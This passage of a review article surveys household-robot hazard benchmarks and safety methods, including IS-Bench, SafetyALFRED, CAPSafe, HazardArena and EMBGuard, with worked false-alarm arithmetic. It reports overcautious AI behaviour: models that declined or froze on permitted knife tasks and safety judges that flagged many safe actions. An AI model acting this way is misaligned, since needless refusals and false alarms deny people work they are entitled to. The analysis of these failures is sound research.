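| CORE | The VLM, from the scene | The laptop or its surroundings, whatever the robot is carrying |
| Sosa Guzmán and colleagues | The VLM, from the scene and the task | Moving the cup through the space above the laptop |

If the user forgets to mention the laptop, Feng and colleagues' system treats it as an ordinary obstacle. CORE and the risk fields can account for hazards the user doesn't mention, but only when the vision-language model detects them.

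### Knives near people

Avoiding a region isn't enough when the task requires contact. *LEASH* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on a physical robot with two such tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. None of the models completed either task safely in any trial. In many trials the robot never started the required movement, and in two it lifted its arm and then declined to continue. In simulation, the two GPT models rarely declined tasks of this kind.

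A risk field might help with the cleaver, because the arm could treat the hand as a region to avoid. It would be less useful for the handover, because "avoid collision" between the knife and the hand would rule out the task, and none of the five relations can specify that the robot should offer the handle first.

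## Household tests of hazards the instruction does not mention, 2024 to 2026

CORE and the risk fields kept a robot out of dangerous places while it moved. Other researchers have tested an earlier step, in which a model chooses the robot's next action or writes its whole plan. In the most informative of these tests, the instruction is harmless, such as "heat the potato", but the room contains a hazard, such as a spoon already inside the microwave.

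### Openly dangerous requests

An early benchmark, *SafeAgentBench* (2024), has 750 tasks covering ten kinds of hazard. In many, the request itself is dangerous, as in "Place the bread on the stove and turn it on". Some describe the dangerous act more vaguely or spread it over a longer job. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the most cautious of eight agents refused only 10% of the openly hazardous tasks. A better language model improved the agents' plans but hardly changed how often they noticed danger.

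*SafeMind* (2025) reports a later run with agents based on GPT-4o. One agent, LLM-Planner, refused 37.0% of the detailed hazardous tasks and carried out 32.3%. It refused 13.3% of the vaguer ones and carried out 36.8%. It apparently failed at the rest without refusing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures don't describe current models either.

Refusing is a sufficient response when a robot is asked to set fire to bread, but a poor one when it is asked to heat a potato and could remove the hazard by taking the spoon out first.

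### IS-Bench checks safety during the task

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) places hazards in the agent's surroundings. Its 161 simulated household scenarios contain 388 risks, some of which appear only after the agent has started work. In one example, an agent that has to put an apple on a plate opens the cabinet and finds that the plate is stained.

The benchmark ties each safety condition to a particular action, because a check at the end would miss some mistakes. For example, the agent should wipe a plate before putting an apple on it, but the final scene looks much the same if it wipes the plate afterwards. About a quarter of the conditions are precautions, which the agent must take before a risky step. The rest, such as turning off the stove, apply afterwards.

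Lu and colleagues compared three prompts. The first only tells the agent to consider potential safety hazards. The second tells it to list the risks before planning. The third gives it the actual safety conditions, which describe the hazards that the instruction leaves out.

| Model | Prompt | Task completed | Completed safely | Precautions taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General reminder | 81.3% | 33.8% | 16.7% |
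| GPT-4o | List risks first | 53.8% | 33.8% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o | Conditions given | 76.3% | 67.5% | 94.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reminder | 78.8% | 42.5% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | List risks first | 75.0% | 52.5% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Conditions given | 66.3% | 58.8% | 100% |

GPT-4o completed twice as many tasks safely when it was told about the hazards. It could evidently carry out most of the precautions but rarely identified which ones were needed. Listing the risks first made it more cautious, but it then failed so many tasks that the share it completed safely stayed the same.

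The scores are fairly rough. The commercial models' task completion percentages are all multiples of 1.25, which suggests that Lu and colleagues tested these models on 80 scenarios instead of 161. If so, Gemini's lead over GPT-4o with the general reminder is seven scenarios.

GPT-4o did much better on the conditions that apply after a risky step, meeting 81.5% of them with only the general reminder. An agent that has just turned on a stove can find that fact in its record of past actions, but it has to spot a bottle of oil beside the burner in the camera images.

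The general reminder hints to the agent that there may be a hazard but does not name it. All three prompts mention safety in some way.

### SafetyALFRED compares spotting a hazard with removing it

Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SafetyALFRED*, tested the same model in two ways in simulated kitchens. In the first test, the model had to determine whether a scene contained a hazard and what it was. In the second, a separate copy of the model had to choose the next action in a household task. If there was a hazard, the only correct choice was the action that removed it.

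These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro when it received a text description of the visible objects as well as the image:

| Hazard | Recognised | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Lit stove burner | 100% | 100% |
| Metal or flammable object in the microwave | 100% | 92.9% |
| Refrigerator left open | 100% | 91.7% |
| Phone, book or paper towels in the sink | 85.7% | 35.7% |
| Food or utensil on a dirty floor | 92.9% | 28.6% |
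| Cabinet left open | 76.5% | 11.8% |
| Average | 92.5% | 60.1% |

The researchers tested Gemini on only 100 examples because of the cost, so each row covers only a few scenes. The gap between hazards recognised and hazards removed was larger for the open models. Qwen3-VL 32B recognised 57.2% of the hazards and removed 19.7%, and Qwen2.5-VL 72B recognised 60.8% and removed 12.3%.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which is stricter for the second job. An agent fails if it puts a potato down before closing the refrigerator, even if it closes the refrigerator next. Across the models, 54% of the wrong actions in the open-refrigerator scenes put the object where the task required it, and some of those agents might have closed the door afterward.

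The prompt in this test partly mentions the hazards. It includes an instruction that the agent "MUST handle all safety hazards first", a subgoal called "Remove Hazard", a wet floor as an example of a hazard, and a demonstration in which an agent removes a hazard from another category. An agent tested with a lit burner, for instance, may already have read about somebody taking a phone out of a sink, but it still has to recognise by itself that the burner is dangerous.

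The prompt's sample answer might have the opposite effect, because it states that there are no current hazards in the scene and then moves on to opening the microwave. Some models may have copied this pattern, but the published results don't show how much difference it made.

High recognition scores also came with many false alarms. Gemini reported a hazard 87.1% of the time when the researchers had not inserted one. Its 92.5% recognition score required naming the right hazard, so it could not have earned that score just by always answering yes. But a robot that stopped whenever Gemini reported a hazard would complete few tasks.

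### CAPSafe puts a dozen hazards in one room

*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) describes every object in text, so the test does not depend on vision. The first of its two parts contains 1,000 single actions, half of them safe. Whether an action is safe depends on the state of the objects. For example, wiping a stove burner is safe when the burner is cold but not when it is hot.

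In the second part, the model has to write a complete plan for one of 243 tasks. The average room has 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, and the average task takes about 22 steps. To microwave a slice of potato, the agent may have to remove a spoon from the microwave, avoid a metal plate, choose a potato that hasn't expired and wash a dirty dish. Afterwards it has to close the doors and turn everything off. Every task has at least one safe solution.

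The last three columns show the share of plans that completed the task without causing any hazard:

| Model | Unsafe single actions recognised | No safety help | Examples and guidelines | The same, then self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 35.8% | 76.1% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 25.9% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.4% | 25.1% | 53.1% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 15.6% | 31.3% | 30.6% |

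The "no safety help" condition comes closest to testing the model on unlabelled hazards. The model receives the task, a text description of the room and two example plans from rooms without hazards. The description gives the model some help by stating properties, such as temperature and cleanliness, that a robot would have to detect.

The best score, 78.2%, is for a condition in which the hazards are at least partly described. The model receives guidelines that summarise the benchmark's hazards and two similar examples in which a plan avoids them, then must look for problems in its own plan and revise it. This review made GPT-5 mini's plans safer, but the share that completed the task fell from 79.8% to 60.9%, so fewer plans were both safe and complete.

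A plan fails the safety test if it causes even one hazard, whether minor, like leaving a cabinet open, or serious, like running a microwave with a knife inside. After self-review, 62% of Gemini's unsafe plans were unsafe only because of hazards that remained at the end.

### A separate model to watch the robot

If a model recognises more hazards when that is its only task, one remedy is to assign that task to a second model. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HazardArena* with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements.

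They built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in danger. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stove. The researchers trained the models only on the safe versions, and the models' skills carried over to the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, a model called π0 completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the hazardous ones. (The researchers used a soft mannequin for the baby and disconnected the power strip.)

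The separate judge was an ordinary vision-language model. It received the instruction, a short label for the planned movement and a camera image, and output "allow" or "refuse". The robot held still after a refusal.

| Judge | Input | Unsafe cases caught | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image and text | 86.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text only | 100% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Image only | 100% | 100% |
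| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and text | 83.3% | 13.8% |

The text-only judge caught every unsafe case because the hazards were largely clear from the instructions. "Insert a fork into a power strip" doesn't call the act dangerous, but the danger is obvious without an image. In this respect the test is closer to SafeAgentBench than to the example of the spoon in the microwave. Adding the image halved the false alarms, but the judge then missed about one unsafe case in seven.

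The larger judge also detected none of the cases involving loss of property, such as throwing valuables in the bin. In one example, it allowed this because it classified the act as harmless.

### What a 15% false alarm rate means at home

Half of the cases in the judge's test were unsafe. With that mixture, about 85% of the smaller judge's alarms would be correct. Most things a household robot does are harmless, so a much smaller share of the same judge's alarms would be correct in a home.

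If p is the share of actions that are hazardous, r the share of hazards the judge catches and f its false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose that 2% of a robot's actions are hazardous. This is an assumption, since nobody has measured the rate for a household robot. Out of 1,000 actions, the judge with image and text would then produce these results:

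| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous actions | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Safe actions | 147 | 833 | 980 |

Only 17 of the 164 alarms, or about 10%, would be real. The robot would stop at roughly one action in six and still carry out three hazardous actions. The text-only judge would catch all 20 hazards but raise about 298 false alarms, so only 6% of its alarms would be real.

The false alarm rate would have to fall from 15% to about 1.8% for half of the alarms to be real. The share of real alarms also depends on the assumed hazard rate, and would be 39% if 10% of actions were hazardous.

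A false alarm usually does much less harm than a fire, so a designer might accept nine unnecessary pauses for each accident avoided, but the owner might not and could switch the judge off. Having an alarm trigger a second, more careful check instead of a full stop would help. Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HomeSafe-Bench*, describe a system like this, in which a small, fast model monitors the video and passes uncertain cases to a larger one. But all 438 of their test videos show a hazard, so the detection rates don't measure how often the system would interrupt safe work.

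### EMBGuard, a model trained only to judge actions

In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms through training. Their model takes an image and a proposed action, and classifies the action as risky or not. If the action is risky, the model also outputs the type of risk and a description of the hazard. It does not have to plan or finish a task.

The training data consist of 15,100 pairs of images and actions, with pictures from an image generator. The researchers varied the scene and the action separately, so that the model couldn't do well just by spotting alarming objects. For example, one set of cases starts with a plant on a windowsill above a power strip:

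- Watering the plant is risky.
- Moving the power strip away is safe, although the hazard is still in the picture.
- Watering the plant is safe if there is no power strip.

Other scenes contain two hazards, and the action determines which one matters. For example, if the plant is over the power strip and an unstable table is nearby, watering the plant could wet the power strip, while moving the plant to the table could cause it to fall.

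Choi and colleagues trained versions with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters. The larger one takes about 0.7 seconds per judgement. On 329 real photographs, it judged 54.3% of the actions correctly, compared with 47.3% for the same model before training, 55.8% for GPT-5.1 and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This is competitive with much larger models, as the paper says, but it is not very reassuring. The test set has 179 risky cases and 150 safe ones, so always answering "risky" would score 54.4%. Gemini showed some of the same bias, flagging 83.3% of the safe cases as risky. On a balanced sample of 40 photographs, people judged 85.6% correctly, while EMBGuard's larger version scored 50.5%, about the same as guessing.

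The model did better on unfamiliar generated images, where training raised its accuracy from 58.3% to 71.2%. Always answering "risky" would score 63.8% on these images, so the model evidently learned something from training. Much of the benefit did not carry over to real photographs.

Choi and colleagues also tested the judges on individual steps from 59 IS-Bench tasks. EMBGuard's larger version flagged 38.5% of the safe steps, compared with 57.2% for Gemini and 29.0% for GPT-5.1. At the assumed hazard rate of 2%, a judge that flagged 38.5% of safe actions would be right in only 5% of its alarms, even if it caught every hazard. The safe steps in IS-Bench may be harder to judge than ordinary housework, because many of them take place close to a hazard.

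### Why models recognise more hazards than they avoid

One explanation is that the task takes up the model's attention. In SafetyALFRED, Qwen3-VL 32B chose the right action in 80.7% of harmless object-handling steps but in only 19.7% of hazardous ones. Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also examined 162 faulty responses by hand. In 55, the model had named the hazard when acting as a judge but then ignored it while doing the task. Only 11 showed a lack of physical knowledge, such as not recognising that a spoon in a microwave is dangerous.

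Passing the judge's answer to the working copy raised the share of hazards that Qwen3-VL 32B removed from 19.7% to 32.5%. This was still far below the 57.2% that the judge recognised, so attention does not seem to be the whole problem. The share removed rose from 0.7% to 71.1% for objects in the microwave but fell from 71.2% to 43.7% for lit burners.

The quality of the warning may be part of the reason. A warning about a pan's overhanging handle, for instance, is not much use if it describes the danger as fire. When Choi and colleagues passed judges' warnings to planning models, the planners chose the right remedy 90.4% of the time if the warning gave the correct hazard and type of risk, but only 28.4% of the time if both were wrong.

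Poor perception causes many failures, but it doesn't explain the gap between recognizing hazards and removing them. Pu and colleagues found that vision-language models often miss important objects in videos of household robots. In SafetyALFRED, adding a text description of the scene raised Gemini's hazard recognition from 52.5% to 92.5% and its hazard removal from 33.1% to 60.1%, so the gap grew from 19 percentage points to 32. The gap was also large in CAPSafe, which didn't require visual perception.

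Plan length matters because small error rates compound. If a plan met all 12 of a room's hazards, and the model handled each as reliably as it recognises unsafe single actions, Qwen3-32B would produce a hazard-free plan 36% of the time (0.918 to the 12th power). Its actual rate was 28.0% without safety help and 50.8% with all of it, so plan length could account for most of its difficulty. For Gemini 3 Pro the same calculation gives 91%, but only 37.5% of its plans were free of hazards without help, so length can't be the main reason for its failures. Length can't explain SafetyALFRED's gap either, because that test covers one action at a time and supplies the correct history at every step.

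Prompt wording had some of the largest effects. With all the safety help in the prompt, Gemini's share of hazard-free plans in CAPSafe rose from 37.5% to 84.8%, close to the 91% expected from its single-action score. But the help included descriptions of the hazards, so the improvement reflects both a reminder to think about safety and information about what to look for.

SafetyALFRED offers a cleaner comparison because Torres-Fonseca and colleagues also gave some judges a long prompt much like the working agent's. With the longer prompt, Qwen2.5-VL 72B's recognition score fell from 60.8% to 44.4%, although the model still had no task to carry out. This drop is about a third of the difference between its recognition and removal scores. The longer prompt made no difference for Qwen3-VL 32B.

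Attention and prompt wording together explain these results best. Both affect whether the model considers the hazard when it chooses an action, and most of these models did better when something brought up the hazard. But they can't explain everything, because the models in Alt's robot tests had usually flagged the hazard before they acted unsafely. In the text games, too, some models did a lot of harm that better moral knowledge alone would probably not have prevented.

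## Correcting a model's sense of danger through experience and feedback, 2024 to 2026

Most of the hazards in the household tests, such as a lit burner or a spoon in the microwave, are dangerous whichever robot is present. Others depend on the type of robot. Wheeled robots can skid on a wet floor, which makes no difference to a drone, and a large fan can blow a drone off course but hardly affects a heavy wheeled robot.

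A VLM that relies on general knowledge may therefore flag something that looks dangerous but is harmless to a particular robot, which leads to needless detours. It may also miss a danger that comes from the robot's own body, sensors or software. *Don't Fool Me Twice* (Ravie, Jong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of blank surfaces such as walls, which few people would think to warn about. A robot that works out its position by tracking visual details in camera images can lose track of its position when facing one, because there is almost nothing to track.

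Telling the model what kind of robot it is steering might help, but the evidence is unclear. In *NaviTrace*, Windecker, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave eight VLMs photographs and asked for a route that suited a pedestrian, a legged robot, a wheeled robot or a cyclist. The best model scored 34.38, compared with 75.40 for human experts. Scores hardly differed between the four cases, but the models' poor overall performance could hide real differences. The benchmark also can't check whether a route suits a robot of particular dimensions.

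### A cost map drawn in advance

*Language as Cost* (Kim et al., 2025) uses a VLM's general knowledge to identify hazards before anything has gone wrong. GPT-4o receives the robot's camera image and lists possible hazards with reasons, such as "A closed door may open abruptly". A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, gives each hazard an "anxiety score" from 1 to 3. As in CORE, a segmentation model and depth data then place the hazards on a map.

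The cost spreads outwards from each hazard:

cost = (a / 3) · exp(−distance² / 2σ²)

A higher score also widens the spread, because the program multiplies the initial σ by log(a/T), where T is a setting. If σ starts at 1 metre and T is 0.5, the costs 1 metre from a hazard are as follows:

| Anxiety score | New σ | Cost at 1 metre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 m | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.39 m | 0.51 |
| 3 | 1.79 m | 0.86 |

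Physical obstacles always cost 1. Where hazards overlap, the map keeps the highest cost, and the robot's planner looks for the cheapest route.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to pass a danger sign that was missing from the original map, a door that opened as the robot approached, and an occupied chair that moved backwards. With the method, it reached its goal without a collision in all 30 runs. With only a map of physical obstacles, it passed the sign every time but failed in all 20 runs with the door or the chair.

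These tests don't measure how much the caution slows the robot when the door stays shut. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that journeys may take slightly longer when there is no hazard. In a corridor with twenty doors that rarely open, the robot would try to keep its distance from all of them. The household safety judges had a similar problem with false alarms.

### Finding the cause after something goes wrong

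Ravie and colleagues' system, DFM2, waits until something disturbs the robot and then asks a VLM for the cause.

The robot first makes a calibration run in a space without hazards to establish the normal range of a monitoring signal. For a drone, the signal might be the distance between its planned and actual positions. For a robot with unreliable sensors, it might be the uncertainty in the robot's position estimate. An adverse event begins when the signal exceeds a threshold θ.

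The system saves images, depth data and positions from the event and turns them into a short account, such as that the robot was supposed to go straight but drifted left. The VLM receives this account with an image and lists visible objects that could have caused the deviation. If it can't identify a clear cause, it has to report that.

When a VLM had to list potential hazards every four seconds, it named 30 to 40 in a 40-second episode. When asked a narrower question after an event, the best model, o4-mini, named fewer than two objects on average, with a precision of 85.7%. Ravie and colleagues contrast this with a precision below 5% for the regular lists, but each episode had only one true cause, so a list of 30 hazards can't score above 3.3% even if it includes the right one.

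### How the robot stores the lesson

If the VLM answers "fan", for example, the system turns the answer into an embedding and compares it with an embedding for each pixel of the image. It averages the pixel embeddings, weighting closer matches more heavily, and stores the result in a "danger library". If part of a later image is similar enough to this entry, the robot treats it as the same kind of hazard, even in a different place.

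The library also records how strong the disturbance was and how far it reached. The program divides the fan into small cubes and predicts the disturbance at position x:

f(x) = A Σ exp(−½ [h²/ℓₕ² + v²/ℓᵥ²]) + b

The sum covers all the cubes, and h and v are the horizontal and vertical distances from each one. A is the strength, ℓₕ and ℓᵥ control the spread, and b is the background error. The program chooses the values that best fit the errors it measured during the event.

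If the fan fills a single cube and A = 0.6 metres, b = 0.05 metres and ℓₕ = 1 metre, the predicted drift at the fan's height is 0.41 metres at 1 metre away and 0.06 metres at 3 metres away. A larger fan fills more cubes, so the robot predicts a stronger effect before encountering it.

The formula uses the same spread in every horizontal direction, so it predicts as much wind behind a fan as in front of it. DFM2 estimates its uncertainty about A and b, which lets the robot plan more cautiously around a hazard it has little data on. This estimate covers only the strength of the fan's effect and does not cover whether the fan was the cause. If the VLM had named a nearby shelf instead, the robot would start avoiding shelves and could still fly into the wind from the next fan.

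### Fans in a warehouse, bedsheets in a corridor

Ravie and colleagues first tested DFM2 on a simulated drone in a warehouse where two or three fans, vents or windows disturbed the air in each aisle. The last three columns cover successful flights only.

| Method | Flights survived | Arrival time | Path length | Total disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance only | 40.9% | 30.2 s | 31.7 m | 10.3 m |
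| Hazards listed in advance by a VLM | 59.1% | 31.4 s | 34.0 m | 8.0 m |
| DFM2 with a fixed distance of 2.5 m | 72.7% | 33.9 s | 33.2 m | 7.4 m |
| Full DFM2 | 81.8% | 31.0 s | 29.3 m | 2.9 m |

The paper reports 25 trials, but the survival rates all match whole numbers of flights out of 22. If each method had 22 flights, the full method survived 18, the advance list 13, and plain obstacle avoidance 9. The full method's lead over the advance list could be due to chance, but its lead over plain obstacle avoidance is more convincing.

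The full method arrived only 0.4 seconds sooner on average, though by a shorter path, so there is little sign that the advance list wasted time. Ravie and colleagues also report that DFM2 reduced total disturbance by more than a factor of three compared with the next best method, but in their table the drop is from 7.4 to 2.9 metres, a factor of about 2.6.

The second test used a real wheeled robot in a corridor 2.5 metres wide, with plain bedsheets hanging near the turns. The bedsheets were a hazard only because of how this robot estimated its position. With its ordinary planner, the robot's position estimate was unreliable for an average of 8.3 seconds per trial. With DFM2 this fell to 3.7 seconds, although the results varied widely. Ravie and colleagues left out the advance list here because its avoidance zones, up to 2.5 metres in radius, would have blocked the corridor.

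DFM2 needs the cause of a hazard to be visible. It can't store the appearance of a vent that the camera never captured, although it can sometimes use a visible clue, such as a wet floor sign, instead.

### When a person corrects the robot

A person can also warn the robot before anything goes wrong. In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) let people add constraints while the robot is moving, such as "Don't drive over the rug". The robot's ordinary mapping software treats a rug as free floor. An object detector called OWLv2 draws a box around the rug in the camera image, and depth data project the box onto the floor. The program then adds this area to the failure set F, which contains everywhere the robot mustn't go:

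F(new) = F(old) ∪ area from the sentence

A robot must plan ahead to stay out of F, because it can get too close to turn away in time. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds every state from which the robot could end up in F even with the best possible steering. All other states make up the safe region, and a safety filter overrides the planner only at the edge of that region.

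In the simulations, the robot moved at 0.1 to 1 metre per second and turned at up to 1 radian per second. The calculation also allowed for disturbances of up to 0.1 metres per second. With these limits, a robot heading straight for a wide rug has to slow down and start turning about 26 centimetres from the edge. A strip of bare floor in front of the rug is therefore unsafe for a robot facing the rug, but not for one driving away.

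To find the safe region, the program calculates a value V for each combination of position and heading. V is negative if the robot could be unable to avoid F. Calculating every value from scratch would be slow, so the program starts from the previous values. Most of these are still correct, because a new rug changes V mainly nearby.

In one test, this update took 3 seconds. After 6, 9 or 12 seconds, Santos and colleagues told the robot to avoid a floor mat and weights. The 12-second warning came too late to keep the robot out of the area completely, so the filter could only steer it out as quickly as possible.

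In two simulated homes and a real test with caution tape, only the robot with both the instruction and the filter respected every constraint. Giving the instruction to the planner without the filter led to collisions or broken rules. The real robot took 26 seconds to reach its goal, compared with 18 when it cut through the taped area.

The wording of the instruction also affected the size of the marked area, which was 0.83 times the correct size for "floormat and weights" but 4.04 times for "exercise station". Each update only adds to F, so the person can correct a missed hazard but not a false alarm such as this oversized area.

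A newer design might allow both. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a single trained filter that receives the constraint as text at every step. Deleting the constraint from the text should then lift the restriction, provided the filter enforces only what the text mentions. The study sets out to test this condition, among other things.

Corrections can also come from a second model. In *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026), a "Safety Inspector" proposes a corrected plan and identifies the constraints that apply. The system stores new constraints for use in other tasks, so it can learn from a faulty plan without having an accident.

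### The problem of the first encounter

Like POLCO's random explorer, a robot that learns from experience must meet the hazard at least once. Oh and colleagues raise this objection to *E2Map* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system from an overlapping team. In *E2Map*, a robot raises the cost around a door or wall after colliding there. In ten simulated runs, it collided with the opening door once and succeeded in the other nine. Kim, Kim and colleagues left the door test out of their trials in a real conference room because a collision might have damaged the robot or the door.

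In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with an example they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and it can't undo the choice. Plaut and colleagues list three ways around this problem: assume that all errors are recoverable, give the agent prior knowledge, or let it ask for help.

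Some methods do not prevent an agent's first mistake. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), for example, aims only to stop an agent from repeating a catastrophic one. In a home, this is acceptable only if the robot and everyone around it can recover from the first mistake.

Suppose a robot will pass some object 50 times, a detour takes 10 seconds, and there is a 10% chance that the object is hazardous. Always taking the detour costs 500 seconds. The alternative is to pass close by once and take detours afterwards only if something goes wrong. If the first encounter with a real hazard costs H seconds, the average cost is

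0.1 × (H + 49 × 10)

If H is 60 seconds, as for a drone that drifts off course and recovers, the average is 55 seconds. Learning from experience has the lower average until H reaches about 4,510 seconds, or 75 minutes. Wrecking a drone could easily be a greater loss than that, and no number of avoided detours would make up for injuring a child.

DFM2's experiments fit this distinction. The real robot met bedsheets, which confused it for a few seconds, while the crashes happened in simulation.

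### What advance knowledge still has to do

The robot needs some idea of whether it could recover from a hazard before first encountering it, so it can't rely on its own experience of that hazard. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues build this judgement into their refusal step, which is for tasks that could cause irreversible harm. Accident reports can help because they describe other people's first encounters with hazards. False alarms would also matter less if the robot used advance knowledge mainly for severe hazards and learned about minor ones by experience.

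Hazard knowledge supplied in advance can already help a robot travel long distances. *Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, November 2026) describes a four-legged robot that hiked 10.1 kilometres in the Swiss Alps, 96.7% of the time without human help. A vision-language model identified the types of ground in view and gave each a risk from 0 to 1, and policies trained by reinforcement learning chose the path and the footholds. Although the robot had never fallen into a lake, it generally kept to the path beside the water. On a second hike, an operator had to stop it as it approached the edge of a lake.

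Miki and colleagues point out that the difference in risk between thin ice, deep mud and loose gravel depends heavily on physical contact and often doesn't show in images. A robot can slip on loose gravel and adjust, but it may not get a second try on thin ice, so it can't safely learn the difference from its camera or its own experience.

The remaining options are to ask for help or stay off the ice. Plaut and colleagues' agent asks a mentor whenever a situation is too unlike those it has seen. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its average performance approaches the mentor's while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act when its input looks unfamiliar. Both methods depend on noticing that something is unfamiliar, so they can miss a hazard that looks familiar, such as thin ice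 under snow much like the snow the robot crossed safely the day before.
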